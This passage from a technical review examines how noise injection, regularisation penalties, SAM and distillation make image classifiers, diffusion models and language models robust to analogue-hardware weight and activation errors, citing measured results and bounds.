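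Their ResNet-32 kept 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.87% for the original digital network. A network trained with 4-bit weights lost more than one percentage point when they transferred it to the simulated devices. On ImageNet, ResNet-34 reached 71.6% accuracy with noise injection, about 6 points higher than with ordinary or 4-bit training. Robustness to rounding therefore carried over poorly to device noise, even though the two perturbations were of similar size.

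Joshi and colleagues also tried four other kinds of training noise: on the input images, on every layer's inputs, on the sums before each activation function, and on the weights in proportion to their size. After tuning, all four gave similar accuracy on CIFAR-10. They conclude that training doesn't need to imitate the hardware in detail, as long as Gaussian noise of the right strength disturbs the signals. But weight noise kept accuracy higher over time, and its strength was set directly from measurements instead of by a search. A detailed model of noise and drift was essential for predicting how accuracy would change on the chip over time.

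*Hardware-aware training* instead simulates the hardware in detail during training. It models programming errors, read noise, circuit noise, limited signal ranges and 8-bit converters. It covers 11 networks with up to 108 million weights, all in simulation, and the table gives test errors for six. The networks without retraining still had their digital scaling factors and normalisation adjusted over 1,000 batches, so correcting outdated averages does not fully explain the gains from retraining.

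| Network and task | Digital | 1 hour, weights not retrained | 1 hour, retrained | 1 year, weights not retrained | 1 year, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 11.7% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30.5% | 47.9% | 32.2% | 55.0% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.9% | 32.5% | 24.8% | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 25.6% | 47.4% | 28.2% | 59.8% | 36.1% |
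| LSTM, text prediction | 72.9% | 73.2% | 72.9% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| RNN-T, speech recognition | 11.8% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 29.1% | 13.3% |

After an hour, five of the 11 retrained networks had lost less than 1% of the difference between their digital accuracy and chance. The recurrent networks (the last two rows) did better than most of the image classifiers. DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers, did worst. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 met the 1% criterion when the phase-change noise was removed from a few sensitive layers, which contain 7% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 2% in ResNet-50.

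A further experiment increased one source of error at a time until the average error in the layers' outputs rose from 15% to 20%. At the same average output error, noise in the layers' inputs or outputs reduced accuracy much more than errors in the weights did. This limits how much the output-divergence penalty can help a complete analogue processor, because training with the penalty perturbs only the weights. The simulated memory of Isik and colleagues avoids the problem because the arithmetic stays digital.

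The two approaches differ on how realistic training noise needs to be. *Hardware-aware training* calls its treatment of read and programming noise crucial, but its main results compare retraining with no retraining, so they do not show how much the realistic shape of the weight noise helps. Joshi and colleagues compared several kinds of noise, but only on a small classifier with errors only in the weights. Training with simple Gaussian noise may be enough to handle weight errors but not errors from converters and circuit noise.

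*Hardware-aware training* also tested distillation from the original digital network. Distillation helped when retraining was short, but the advantage disappeared with longer retraining for most networks, though one speech network was a clear exception. Distillation's lead over noise injection in shorter experiments may therefore come partly from faster learning rather than a more robust final network.

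### Penalties without a noise model

Duque, Freire and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness*, train without injecting noise at all. They consider noise in the activations, the signals that units pass on, instead of noise in the weights. If the activations a_j carry errors n_j, unit i in the next layer receives

Σ_j w_ij a_j + Σ_j w_ij n_j + b_i.

A fluctuation in temperature or supply voltage can give every unit in a layer the same error n. The second sum is then n Σ_j w_ij, which is zero if the weights entering each unit add up to zero. Duque and colleagues therefore penalise |Σ_j w_ij|, which eliminated the effect of shared noise in their simulations.

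Independent errors don't cancel in this way, so Duque and colleagues reduce their effect by using the sigmoid activation function, which is nearly flat for large positive and negative inputs. They penalise its slope at each unit's input, which pushes the units into the flat regions, where errors hardly affect the output. A second penalty on squared weights stops the network from reaching those regions just by enlarging its weights, which would also amplify the noise.

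They tested small networks with two hidden layers. On FashionMNIST, independent noise with a variance of 1 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 53.9 points, from 87.8%, and the regularised network's by 7.2 points, from 85.4%. Under noise, the regularised network was therefore about 44 points more accurate, a large gain but smaller than the "over 53%" in the abstract. Without noise, it was 2.4 points less accurate.

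The method needs no noise samples, but its user has to know whether the errors are shared or independent, because each kind needs its own penalty. The user also has to find the penalty strengths by trial and error, whereas Joshi and colleagues could take their one noise setting from a measurement.

Duque and colleagues did not test weight noise, and these results may not carry over to it. Perturbing the weights by δ_ij adds Σ_j δ_ij a_j to unit i's input, and making the weights sum to zero does not reduce this term. Flat activation functions should help, since they suppress small input errors whatever their source, but the ReLU units common in image classifiers are flat only for negative inputs.

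### Measurements on physical chips

Joshi and colleagues also programmed the 361,722 weights of their ResNet-32 onto 723,444 phase-change devices on a physical chip, without first excluding defective devices. The programming procedure reached its target on 99.1% of the devices it set to non-zero values. They read the conductances back at intervals over a day and used them as weights in software.

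About 25 seconds after programming, accuracy was 93.75%, close to the simulated 93.7%. With one drift correction per layer, it stayed above 92.6% for a day. Re-estimating the batch-normalisation averages from 2,600 training images kept accuracy above 93.5%. The second correction works better because it adjusts each column of the array separately. Joshi and colleagues' model of noise and drift predicted the measured accuracy well, which gives some support to simulations of larger networks and longer periods.

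The experiment includes real programming errors, defective devices and drift, but not the errors of multiplying inside the array, because the chip read its devices one at a time and software did the multiplication. It also tested only one network on one prototype chip, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would vary between chips.

Work with newer devices also combines measurement and simulation. *A Dual‐Programmable 2M NOR Flash Architecture for Energy‐Efficient In‐Memory Computing* evaluates classification on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a device model and tables of measured currents, but its array holds only one fully connected layer. In *Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) use a much larger phase-change chip for object detection, which requires a network to locate objects as well as name them.

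Full analogue computation can introduce errors that no fixed change to the weights reproduces. Klein modelled BrainScaleS-2, an analogue neuromorphic chip, and found that its arithmetic is not generally associative, so the result of a sum can depend on how the chip groups the terms. A network can learn to tolerate such effects if its forward passes run on the chip during training, but the speed and availability of the hardware often limit this.

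### Repeated errors in diffusion models

A diffusion model runs the same network many times to generate an image, whereas a classifier processes an image only once. Generation starts from random noise. At each step, the network estimates the remaining noise, and the program removes part of it. On an analogue chip, every step uses the same imperfect weights.

*ASSERT* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated this process with a noise model fitted to measurements from flash-memory chips. The variance of each weight's error is a constant plus a term proportional to the weight's magnitude. The simulation draws these errors once for each chip and keeps them fixed, but the noise in the circuits' outputs changes with every multiplication. The modelled errors closely matched measurements from 100 physical chips (R² = 0.993), but the image generation was simulated.

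The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for DDIM, a standard generation method that adds no new randomness after the start, and for their method, ASSERT. The results are Fréchet inception distances (FID), which compare the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better.

| Steps | DDIM, clean weights | DDIM, noisy weights | ASSERT, clean weights | ASSERT, noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
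| 10 | 18.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 33.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 163.4 | 4.5 | 21.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 182.6 | 4.2 | 80.4 |

With clean weights, more steps always improve the images. With noisy weights, DDIM does best at 50 steps and then gets much worse. Feng and colleagues explain this with a linear approximation. If e_i is the error in the image before step i, then

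e_{i+1} = J_i e_i + H_i δ,

where J_i describes how the step passes on an existing error and H_i how the weight error δ adds to it. The final error is the sum of what each step contributes, after the later steps have passed it on. If 100 contributions have length 1 and independent directions, their sum has a typical length of 10. If they all point the same way, its length is 100. Reusing the same δ can make the contributions point in similar directions.

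ASSERT adds fresh random noise to the image during the early steps and gradually reduces it to zero. This changes the images the network processes, so the same weight errors should affect them in more varied ways. It requires no retraining or extra runs of the network. At 100 steps, it lowers the noisy FID from 33.5 to 5.9, close to the clean value, but at 1,000 steps the images are still poor.

Other experiments support adding the randomness early. Weight errors did more damage when Feng and colleagues applied them only in the first 20 or so of 100 steps than when they applied them only in the last 20. Adding randomness only in the late steps also worked much less well than adding it early. But the researchers did not measure the directions of the errors, so the alignment explanation remains a hypothesis.

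Training with an output-divergence penalty could address a different part of the problem by reducing the error from each step. The penalty compares outputs after a single pass and does not penalise errors at different steps for pointing the same way. In the linear approximation, halving every step's contribution halves the final error, however many steps there are. Combining such training with ASSERT might therefore work better than either alone, but Feng and colleagues compare only image-generation methods on ordinarily trained networks.

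## When training noise and test noise differ

Joshi and colleagues matched their training noise to the error they had measured on their devices, and most later work on analogue hardware tries to do the same. Jacobson and colleagues asked whether a network that will face noise of strength σ_test should train with stronger noise. Their experiments also show how much a wrong guess about the test noise hurts performance, which matters because errors vary between chips and over time. Like the other two noise studies described below, theirs perturbs the task loss rather than using an output-divergence penalty, so applying its results to the penalty requires further argument.

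### Training with stronger noise

Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with noise injection for 200 passes through the data. The noise strength σ is a fraction of the largest weight in each filter. Each figure is an average over three trained networks, each tested with ten draws of noise.

| σ_train | No test noise | σ_test = 0.02 | σ_test = 0.03 | σ_test = 0.05 | σ_test = 0.07 |
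|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.02 | 78.9% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| 0.03 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.06 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 59.3% |
| 0.07 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 75.2% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

In every column with test noise, the best network was trained with more noise than it was tested with. At σ_test = 0.02, its advantage over training with σ_train = σ_test is only 0.01 points, far less than the variation between training runs. The advantage grows to 0.4 points at 0.03, 0.6 at 0.05 and 2.0 at 0.07. The 2.0 could be an underestimate, because the best σ_train there was the largest one tried.

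Underestimating the test noise hurts performance more than overestimating it. At σ_test = 0.07, training with σ_train = 0.02 scores 11 points below the best setting. At σ_test = 0.02, training with σ_train = 0.08 scores 1.4 points below the best setting. When the test noise is uncertain, it is therefore safer to overestimate it, at least within this range.

Overestimating the test noise when choosing σ_train lowers clean accuracy. The drop is about half a point for σ_train up to 0.05 and 2.3 points at 0.08. Much stronger training noise can reduce accuracy far more, as it did for the vision transformer of Yao and colleagues.

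All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Jacobson and colleagues kept the weights from whichever training pass gave the highest accuracy on the test images under noise. This helps ordinary training more than training with strong noise, because accuracy under noise peaks early and then declines in ordinary training, but keeps rising until training converges when the training noise is strong. The benefit of strong noise would probably look larger without this selection.

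### A bound that can favour stronger noise

Jacobson and colleagues support their result with a PAC-Bayes bound, a kind of theorem that limits how much worse a randomly perturbed network can do on new data than on its training data. Let L_D(w) be the expected loss on new data, L_S(w) the average loss on n training examples, and k the number of weights. For small noise with σ_train > σ_test, the bound states that with high probability

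E_{δ∼N(0,σ_test²)}[L_D(w + δ)] ≤ E_{δ∼N(0,σ_train²)}[L_S(w + δ)] + √{[(k/4) log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ_train²)) + C]/(n − 1)}.

The constant C depends on n, k and the required confidence, but not on the noise.

The proof starts from an existing bound for the case where the noise is the same in training and testing. Jacobson and colleagues then use the second-order expansion given earlier for noise injection, in which the loss on new data increases with σ if its Hessian has a positive trace. In that case, any upper bound on the loss at σ_train also holds at the smaller σ_test.

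On the right-hand side of the bound, raising σ_train increases the training loss, because the network has to work under stronger noise, and decreases the square root, because the weights are smaller relative to the noise. In terms of the description-length argument for flat minima, stronger noise means the weights need less precision. If the square root falls by more than the training loss rises, the bound is lower with σ_train > σ_test than with matched noise.

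For a network of this size, however, the bound is too loose to set the noise level. With 11.2 million weights, 50,000 training images and σ_train equal to the root-mean-square weight, the square root is about 6.2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit it further until the noise is about seven and a half times as large as a typical weight, and no useful network could work with that much noise. Reducing the bound also doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. The theorem assumes noise of the same size on every weight, while the experiments scale it filter by filter.

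Comparing accuracy on training and test images gives more persuasive evidence. Jacobson and colleagues trained the same architecture on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and measured its accuracy on both sets of images with σ = 0.05. The network trained at σ_train = 0.05 correctly classified 78.8% of the training images and 48.5% of the test images. The one trained at 0.08 scored lower on the training images, at 68.5%, but higher on the test images, at 54.3%. Stronger training noise therefore made the task harder to fit but reduced overfitting. If it helps mainly by reducing overfitting, it should help less when there is enough training data that the network barely overfits.

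### SAM, vanishing gradients and gradual noise

SAM perturbs the weights along the gradient of the loss instead of at random. The next table compares it with noise injection on CIFAR-100, using the best setting found for each level of test noise. The ramped versions start training with no perturbation and increase it gradually.

| Method | σ_test = 0.02 | σ_test = 0.03 | σ_test = 0.05 | σ_test = 0.07 |
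|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection, constant | 77.7% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| Noise injection, ramped | 78.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 65.3% |
| SAM, constant | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 53.6% |
| SAM, ramped | 79.5% | 77.6% | 68.1% | 60.2% |

SAM is best when the test noise is weak, partly because it makes a better classifier even without noise. With a perturbation of length ρ = 0.2, its clean accuracy is 81.2%, compared with 79.3% for ordinary training. Noise injection does much better when the test noise is strong. The ranking also reversed between σ_test = 0.02 and 0.07 in ResNets with 9 to 50 layers and in wider networks.

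The best constant ρ for SAM stayed at 0.2 or 0.3 even as the test noise grew. At ρ = 0.8, clean accuracy fell to 72.3%, and accuracy at σ_test = 0.07 was 19.0%, far below that of ordinary training. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this drop to the gradients that SAM uses for its updates. The loss is much steeper along SAM's perturbation than along a random one, so training moves quickly towards flat regions. The gradient is small in a flat region, and with a large ρ training almost stops there before it has found a low loss. They call this a flatness-induced vanishing gradient. Noise injection has the same problem in a milder form.

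Measurements support this account. With SAM, the gradients were much smaller and the weights moved a much shorter distance during training. But Jacobson and colleagues used the same initial learning rate for all their CIFAR-100 networks. Raising it to compensate for the small gradients would test whether gradient size alone is responsible.

The gradients are smallest early in training, when the learning rate is highest, which is the reason for ramping up the perturbation. In the version that worked best for noise injection, the strength at step t is

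σ_t = σ_max · min(t/T, 1),

where T is the length of the ramp. Jacobson and colleagues call it quadratic because the variance σ_t² grows with the square of t. For σ_test = 0.07, the best ramp for noise injection took a little over half of training and ended at σ_max = 0.1. SAM did best with a ramp over the first quarter, ending at ρ = 1.0.

The rise from 61.4% to 65.3% under noise injection may come from increasing the noise gradually or from its higher final strength, since the ramp ended at 0.1 and the constant settings stopped at 0.08. The best ramp ending at 0.08 reached 63.3%, so the gradual increase accounts for about half of the gain. The rest came from going to 0.1, which Jacobson and colleagues did not try as a constant strength. Networks ramped to 0.12 did worse than those ramped to 0.1.

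### Simulated resistive and flash memory

Jacobson and colleagues tested the trained networks on more realistic errors by simulating two kinds of analogue memory, resistive memory and a type of flash memory called SONOS. Programming errors in both depend on the stored value, unlike the training noise. The total weight error was about ten times as large in the resistive memory as in the flash.

| Training | Resistive memory | Flash memory |
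|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.6% | 79.3% |
| SAM, constant, ρ = 0.2 to 0.4 | 66.3% to 68.4% | 80.1% to 80.3% |
| SAM, ramped | 66.2% | 80.8% |
| Noise injection, σ_train = 0.03 | 71.5% | 79.0% |
| Noise injection, σ_train = 0.05 | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Noise injection, σ_train = 0.07 | 72.5% | 77.2% |
| Noise injection, ramped | 74.3% | 78.9% |

On resistive memory, noise injection improves accuracy by up to 8.7 points. On flash, every network trained with noise injection is less accurate than the ordinary one. Flash errors are so small that the ordinary network keeps its full clean accuracy of 79.3%, so there is no lost accuracy to recover, and training with noise still lowers clean accuracy. SAM is the most accurate on flash for the same reason that it is the most accurate without noise.

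This qualifies the paper's summary that both methods improve robustness over ordinary training on the simulated hardware. Noise injection did so only on resistive memory. The paper also reports a further gain from ramping on both devices, but ramped SAM did worse than constant SAM at ρ = 0.3 or 0.4 on resistive memory, and ramped noise injection did no better than the weakest constant noise on flash.

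The resistive memory's errors reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 65.6%, about as much as Gaussian noise of strength 0.04 would. This estimate comes from interpolating between the network's accuracies at σ_test = 0.03 and 0.05, and the networks trained with noise at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 give nearly the same value. So the best constant setting for the training noise, 0.05, was again slightly stronger than the test noise. The size of the errors also mattered much more for predicting accuracy than their dependence on the stored value.

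Jacobson and colleagues found the same when they drew the test noise from a Laplace distribution. At the highest level tested, a standard deviation of about 0.057, ordinary training gave 54.1%, training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.07 gave 68.0%, and training with the same Laplace noise as in the test gave 68.3%. Training with Gaussian noise of roughly the right strength therefore improved the result by about 14 points, and matching the shape of the noise added another 0.3.

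### Noise whose strength varies

A single training strength suits a single test strength, but temperature, voltage and ageing change the noise of real analogue circuits. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, therefore draw a new strength for each training image:

σ_var ∼ N(ασ_train, θ), noise ∼ N(0, σ_var),

where σ_train is the expected hardware noise and the second argument of N is a standard deviation. They add this noise to the activations after every layer, not to the weights, so their values of σ are not comparable with those above. On CIFAR-10, α made little difference and they fixed it at 0.45. The best θ was roughly 0.4σ_train. With these values, only about 8% of the images get noise stronger than σ_train, and the root-mean-square strength is 0.6σ_train.

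They tested each network at noise strengths from 0.1 to 3.0 and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against noise strength. They then divided this area by the area under an ideal curve, where the accuracy at each strength comes from a separate network trained at that strength. The following table gives this ratio for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| σ_train | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
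|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 37.9% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 71.0% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| Varying strength | 43.2% | 51.8% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.5% | 97.0% |

The paper's headline results, a rise from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, are ratios of this kind, not accuracies. Stronger noise alone would give some of the improvement over a fixed strength of 0.5, but the best fixed strength, 1.9, reached only 84.7%, less than varying noise centred on a hardware level of 0.5. At σ_train itself, varying noise was about as accurate as fixed noise, with differences between −0.4 and +1.0 points on CIFAR-10.

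At hardware levels of 0.1 and 0.3 the method gained little. At 0.3 it also lost accuracy at σ_train on the harder datasets, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of θ. They tested a range of conditions but held the noise at one level in each test, so they did not test noise that changes while the network is running.

In these experiments, a network trained at a fixed noise strength was most accurate at that strength and less accurate when the test noise was either weaker or stronger. The networks of Jacobson and colleagues always improved as the test noise fell. Batch normalisation may explain the difference. Strong activation noise adds to the variance of each channel, so the averages stored during training include this extra variance and are wrong at any other strength. If Wang and colleagues draw a separate strength for each image, the averages for a batch never fit any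 one image exactly, and the network has to learn to tolerate the mismatch. Re-estimating the averages at each test strength would show how much of the method's benefit this explains.

Wang and colleagues also compared noise injection with SAM and 4-bit quantisation, both used without training noise. Both improved on ordinary training, quantisation more than SAM, but noise injection was far better than either. Klein reports a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, measuring the noise strength at which accuracy falls halfway to chance. For a ResNet-18, this was 0.49 after ordinary training, at most 0.67 with 4-bit quantisation and 3.02 with noise injection.

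### Noise in one layer at a time

The halfway strength comes from earlier work by the same group. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) called it the midpoint noise level and estimated it by fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy at many noise strengths. They added noise to the activations after one layer at a time to find where the network was sensitive. They used three small networks: a fully connected one, LeNet-5 and a convolutional one for speech commands.

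When noise was added after every layer of a batch-normalised LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, the midpoint was 0.20 after ordinary training and 1.95 when training and test used the same noise. When only one layer had noise at a time, the first and last layers tended to be the most sensitive.

How the networks adapted depended on the kind of noise. With additive noise of fixed size, the weights grew. In the batch-normalised LeNet-5, the average weight in the five layers with trainable weights was 13 to 51 times as large as in a network whose weights Borras and colleagues had limited to between −1 and 1. Without batch normalisation there was little difference. The noise is added before the normalisation, so larger weights make the signal larger relative to the noise, and the normalisation then shrinks both together. The network gets the benefit without passing overly large activations to later layers.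 This is the rescaling described earlier for fixed-size weight noise. In a dissertation, Klein states the opposite, that batch normalisation suppresses the growth because it removes the scale of the activations, but it does so only after the noise has been added.

Multiplicative noise multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1. Some layers of batch-normalised networks tolerated such noise with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰ while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by no more than 10 points. The activations in these layers had split into a group near zero and a group of very large values. Multiplying zero by a random number still gives zero, so the distinction between zero and non-zero survives however strong the noise is. When Borras and colleagues replaced the activations in each group with a single value, accuracy barely changed, which confirms that the two groups acted as a binary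 code.

This robustness disappears if additive noise comes first. When both kinds of noise were strong, accuracy fell to chance in that order, because the zeros were no longer zeros by the time they were multiplied. When the multiplication came first, the network still worked, even with additive noise up to about ten times as large. These networks were trained and tested with the same noise, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer from one kind to another. But it suggests that transfer could be limited, because a network may adapt to a feature of its training noise that the test noise lacks.

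The layer measurements can also guide how many times to run each layer. Averaging several runs of a noisy layer reduces its noise, just as averaging over several memory cells does. Borras and colleagues compared running every layer twice with concentrating the same total number of runs on the more sensitive layers. For a LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, accuracy was 57.2% with two runs per layer and 62.4% with the targeted runs. One could also use the measurements to vary the strength of training noise by layer, but they did not try this.

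### What should carry over to the penalty

The PAC-Bayes bound holds for any weights, however they were trained, so it also covers a network trained with the output-divergence penalty. On training examples the network fits well, the penalty with λ = 1 is nearly the same as noise injection. Strong noise should therefore also regularise a network trained with the penalty, at least late in training.

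For weak noise, the penalty depends on λ and σ only through the product λσ². One could therefore keep σ_train equal to σ_test and raise λ to get the extra regularisation, which noise injection does not allow. The same quadratic formula predicts little benefit from varying the strength of weak noise, because it depends only on the average of σ². Strengths drawn as in Wang and colleagues' method should therefore act like a fixed strength of 0.6σ_train. Their small gains at low noise fit this prediction, though the poor choice of θ may also have limited them. At high noise, where their gains are large, the quadratic formula no longer applies.

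Vanishing gradients should be less of a problem with the penalty than with noise injection or SAM, which compute their whole update at the perturbed weights. With the penalty, the task loss is computed at the clean weights, so its gradient doesn't vanish just because the perturbed copy is in a flat region. The penalty may therefore need no ramp. But very strong noise at the start could push the network towards constant outputs, and a ramp might help prevent that.

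The closest direct evidence is the phase-change memory test by Isik and colleagues, which compared two strengths of training noise under the same memory errors. On CIFAR-10 with mapping but no sign protection, the network trained at σ = 0.01 was 4.4 points more accurate than the one trained at σ = 0.006, and 7.8 points more accurate when sensitive weights had extra cells. The memory errors were probably stronger than either training noise, because they harmed an ordinary network more than Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01 did. The result therefore shows that underestimating the noise by less is better, but not that overestimating it helps.

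With full protection, the memory errors hardly affected even the ordinary network, so both levels of training noise were probably too high. The two noise-trained networks were equally accurate there and no worse than the ordinary one, so the excess noise did no harm, unlike in the flash simulation. But σ = 0.01 may have been too weak to reduce accuracy noticeably. On ImageNet, the network trained with weaker noise was 0.2 points more accurate in both settings where it worked, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

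A full test would repeat Jacobson and colleagues' grid using the penalty instead of noise injection, and train several networks with the same λσ² but different σ. If those networks were equally accurate at each level of test noise, strong training noise would help only through regularisation, which a larger λ could also provide. If the networks with larger σ did better, training would have to include the large perturbations themselves.

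## Language models under noise and compression

Most of the experiments so far scored a single answer per input. A language model generates its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early error can change everything that follows.

### Divergence over a whole reply

Let y_<t stand for the tokens of a reply before position t. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the divergence between whole replies is therefore a sum:

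D_KL(p_w(·|x) ‖ p_{w+δ}(·|x)) = Σ_t E_{y_<t∼p_w}[D_KL(p_w(·|x, y_<t) ‖ p_{w+δ}(·|x, y_<t))].

A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over 300 tokens, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything. The formula averages over text generated by the clean network. Swapping the arguments of the divergence would average over the perturbed copy's text instead. The two averages can differ a lot because, after its first changed token, the copy continues from text that the clean network might never have produced.

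Even a tiny perturbation changes most replies. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) rounded the weights of three chat models (3 to 4 billion weights each) to 8 bits. This changed the average log-probability of reference text by at most 0.002 per token, yet in one test only 7%, 8% and 35% of the three models' replies stayed the same token for token. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the differences. If each token has a 2% chance of changing, a reply of 128 tokens (the limit in this test) has only a 7.5% chance of staying the same. Many such changes alter the wording but not the content.

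On an analogue chip, the same δ also acts at every position, so its errors don't average out over a long reply as independent errors would.

### Analog Foundation Models

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion), to tolerate such errors. Büchel also led the work on the worst-case penalty, but their method here is a form of noisy-student distillation.

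1. The original model writes 20 billion tokens of text, starting each sequence from scratch. This replaces the original training data, which developers seldom release.
2. A student version of the model reads this text. Each forward pass adds Gaussian noise to its weights, with a standard deviation of 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each channel, and rounds the inputs and outputs of its layers to 8 bits.
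3. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards those of the original model. The loss has no separate term for predicting the text.
4. After each update, the program clips the weights to within a few standard deviations of zero.

The teacher generated the text, so the sum above applies with the teacher as the clean network. If the distillation loss is the KL divergence from teacher to student, minimising it at each token also minimises the divergence between whole sequences.

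Büchel and colleagues tested how much the teacher matters by training Phi-3 on a billion tokens of web text. Its average benchmark score was 67.0% with distillation and 58.9% with the ordinary task loss. They measured both scores without weight noise, so the result shows that a teacher preserves what the model had learned, as Yao and colleagues found for a vision transformer, but not that it reduces sensitivity to noise.

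The main tests simulated programming errors using a noise model fitted to a 64-core phase-change chip. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with ten noise draws per benchmark. The third row shows a model trained by distillation with 4-bit weights (LLM-QAT), and the last row shows the original model rounded to 4 bits after training (SpinQuant).

| Model | Phi-3, no noise | Phi-3, noise | Llama, no noise | Llama, noise |
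|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 62.0% | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| Trained for analogue hardware | 68.4% | 66.2% | 43.2% | 40.9% |
| Trained with 4-bit weights | 65.7% | 60.6% | 40.2% | 37.9% |
| Rounded to 4 bits afterwards | 67.6% | 43.7% | 42.4% | 33.0% |

The training reduced the points lost to noise by about three quarters, from 8.0 to 2.2 in Phi-3 and from 9.8 to 2.3 in Llama. With noise, the retrained models still score 3.8 and 4.6 points below the originals. Roughly half of that gap comes from the training and the 8-bit signals and is present without weight noise. The gap is widest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. The original Llama solves 45.8% of them, while the retrained one solves 36.3% without noise and 30.8% with it.

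The method's lead over 4-bit training under this noise comes partly from higher accuracy without noise. Both Llama models lose 2.3 points to noise, so the method's 3.0-point lead is the same with and without it. For Phi-3, the lead is 2.7 points without noise and 5.6 with it. When Büchel and colleagues doubled the noise, the lead grew to 20.6 points, which is stronger evidence for training with random errors.

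Clipping seems to have helped more than training noise. Under hardware noise, the original Phi-3 scored 62.9% in a separate set of runs, a version trained with clipping scored 65.4%, and adding training noise raised this to 66.0%. The clipped version had also been through 10 billion tokens of distillation, so clipping may not account for all of the first gain. Clipping should still help, because removing outliers reduces the errors in all the other weights. This weakens the perturbation, even if the network is no less sensitive to a perturbation of a given size.

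Büchel and colleagues also rounded the finished models to 4 bits without further training, and the scores fell by only 1.8 points in Phi-3 and 1.3 in Llama. Both still scored higher than the models trained with 4-bit weights. This is a rare case of a language model trained with Gaussian noise also tolerating rounding, but they attribute this mostly to clipping, which left rounding errors about half as large as in the models trained with 4-bit weights.

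The training takes a lot of computation. For Phi-3, it took 230 hours on 96 older graphics processors. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) keep the original weights fixed on the analogue arrays and train only small added matrices. They report a lower loss on held-out text under several kinds of analogue noise, for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights.

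### Diffusion and autoregressive models

An *autoregressive* model writes from left to right and never revises a token. A *diffusion language model* starts with a reply of all blanks and fills them in over many rounds, usually the most certain ones first. It can leave an uncertain word blank until more of the surrounding text is filled in.

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested which kind tolerates fixed weight errors better. They drew one set of errors, scaled to each weight's size, and used it for every question and step, as on a programmed chip. They also ran the large matrix multiplications of several models on 16 flash-memory chips and did all other computation digitally. The table gives GSM8K results for two models with 8 billion weights.

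| Model | Digital | On chip | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (autoregressive) | 74.8% | 51.2% | 23.6 |
| LLaDA (diffusion, 256 rounds) | 70.2% | 62.8% | 7.4 |

Feng and colleagues separate the gap in clean accuracy from the difference in how much accuracy each model loses to noise. LLaDA trails the other model by 4.6 points in digital form but leads by 11.6 points on the chips, so it loses 16.2 points less.

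Besides writing text in a different order, these two models had different numbers of worked examples in their prompts, and Llama-3 was trained on 6.5 times as much text. Feng and colleagues treat the extra training as an advantage for Llama-3, but it could also have made the model's outputs more sensitive to changes in its weights.

A fairer comparison used small models of both kinds, trained in the same way. At 125 million weights, running on the chips raised the autoregressive model's loss by 0.75% and the diffusion model's by 0.19%. At 45 million weights, the increases were 1.14% and 0.84%. The autoregressive models started with lower loss at both sizes and still had lower loss on the chips, despite the larger increases.

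Feng and colleagues favour the explanation that autoregressive models commit to each token as soon as they generate it, so an error enters the context of all later tokens. Redrawing the weight errors in every round gave the diffusion models no consistent benefit, so their robustness does not come from averaging over rounds. Forcing a token into the text in round 8 instead of round 0 reduced the share of later tokens that differed from the reference from 0.85 to 0.30 in the larger of the two small models. Part of this reduction may be because a token forced in later has fewer blanks left to influence.

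Late commitment cannot easily explain the results of the matched models, though, because validation loss is normally measured on existing text, where the model's own errors are not fed back to it. The smaller increase in loss suggests that diffusion models' individual predictions are also less sensitive to changes in the weights.

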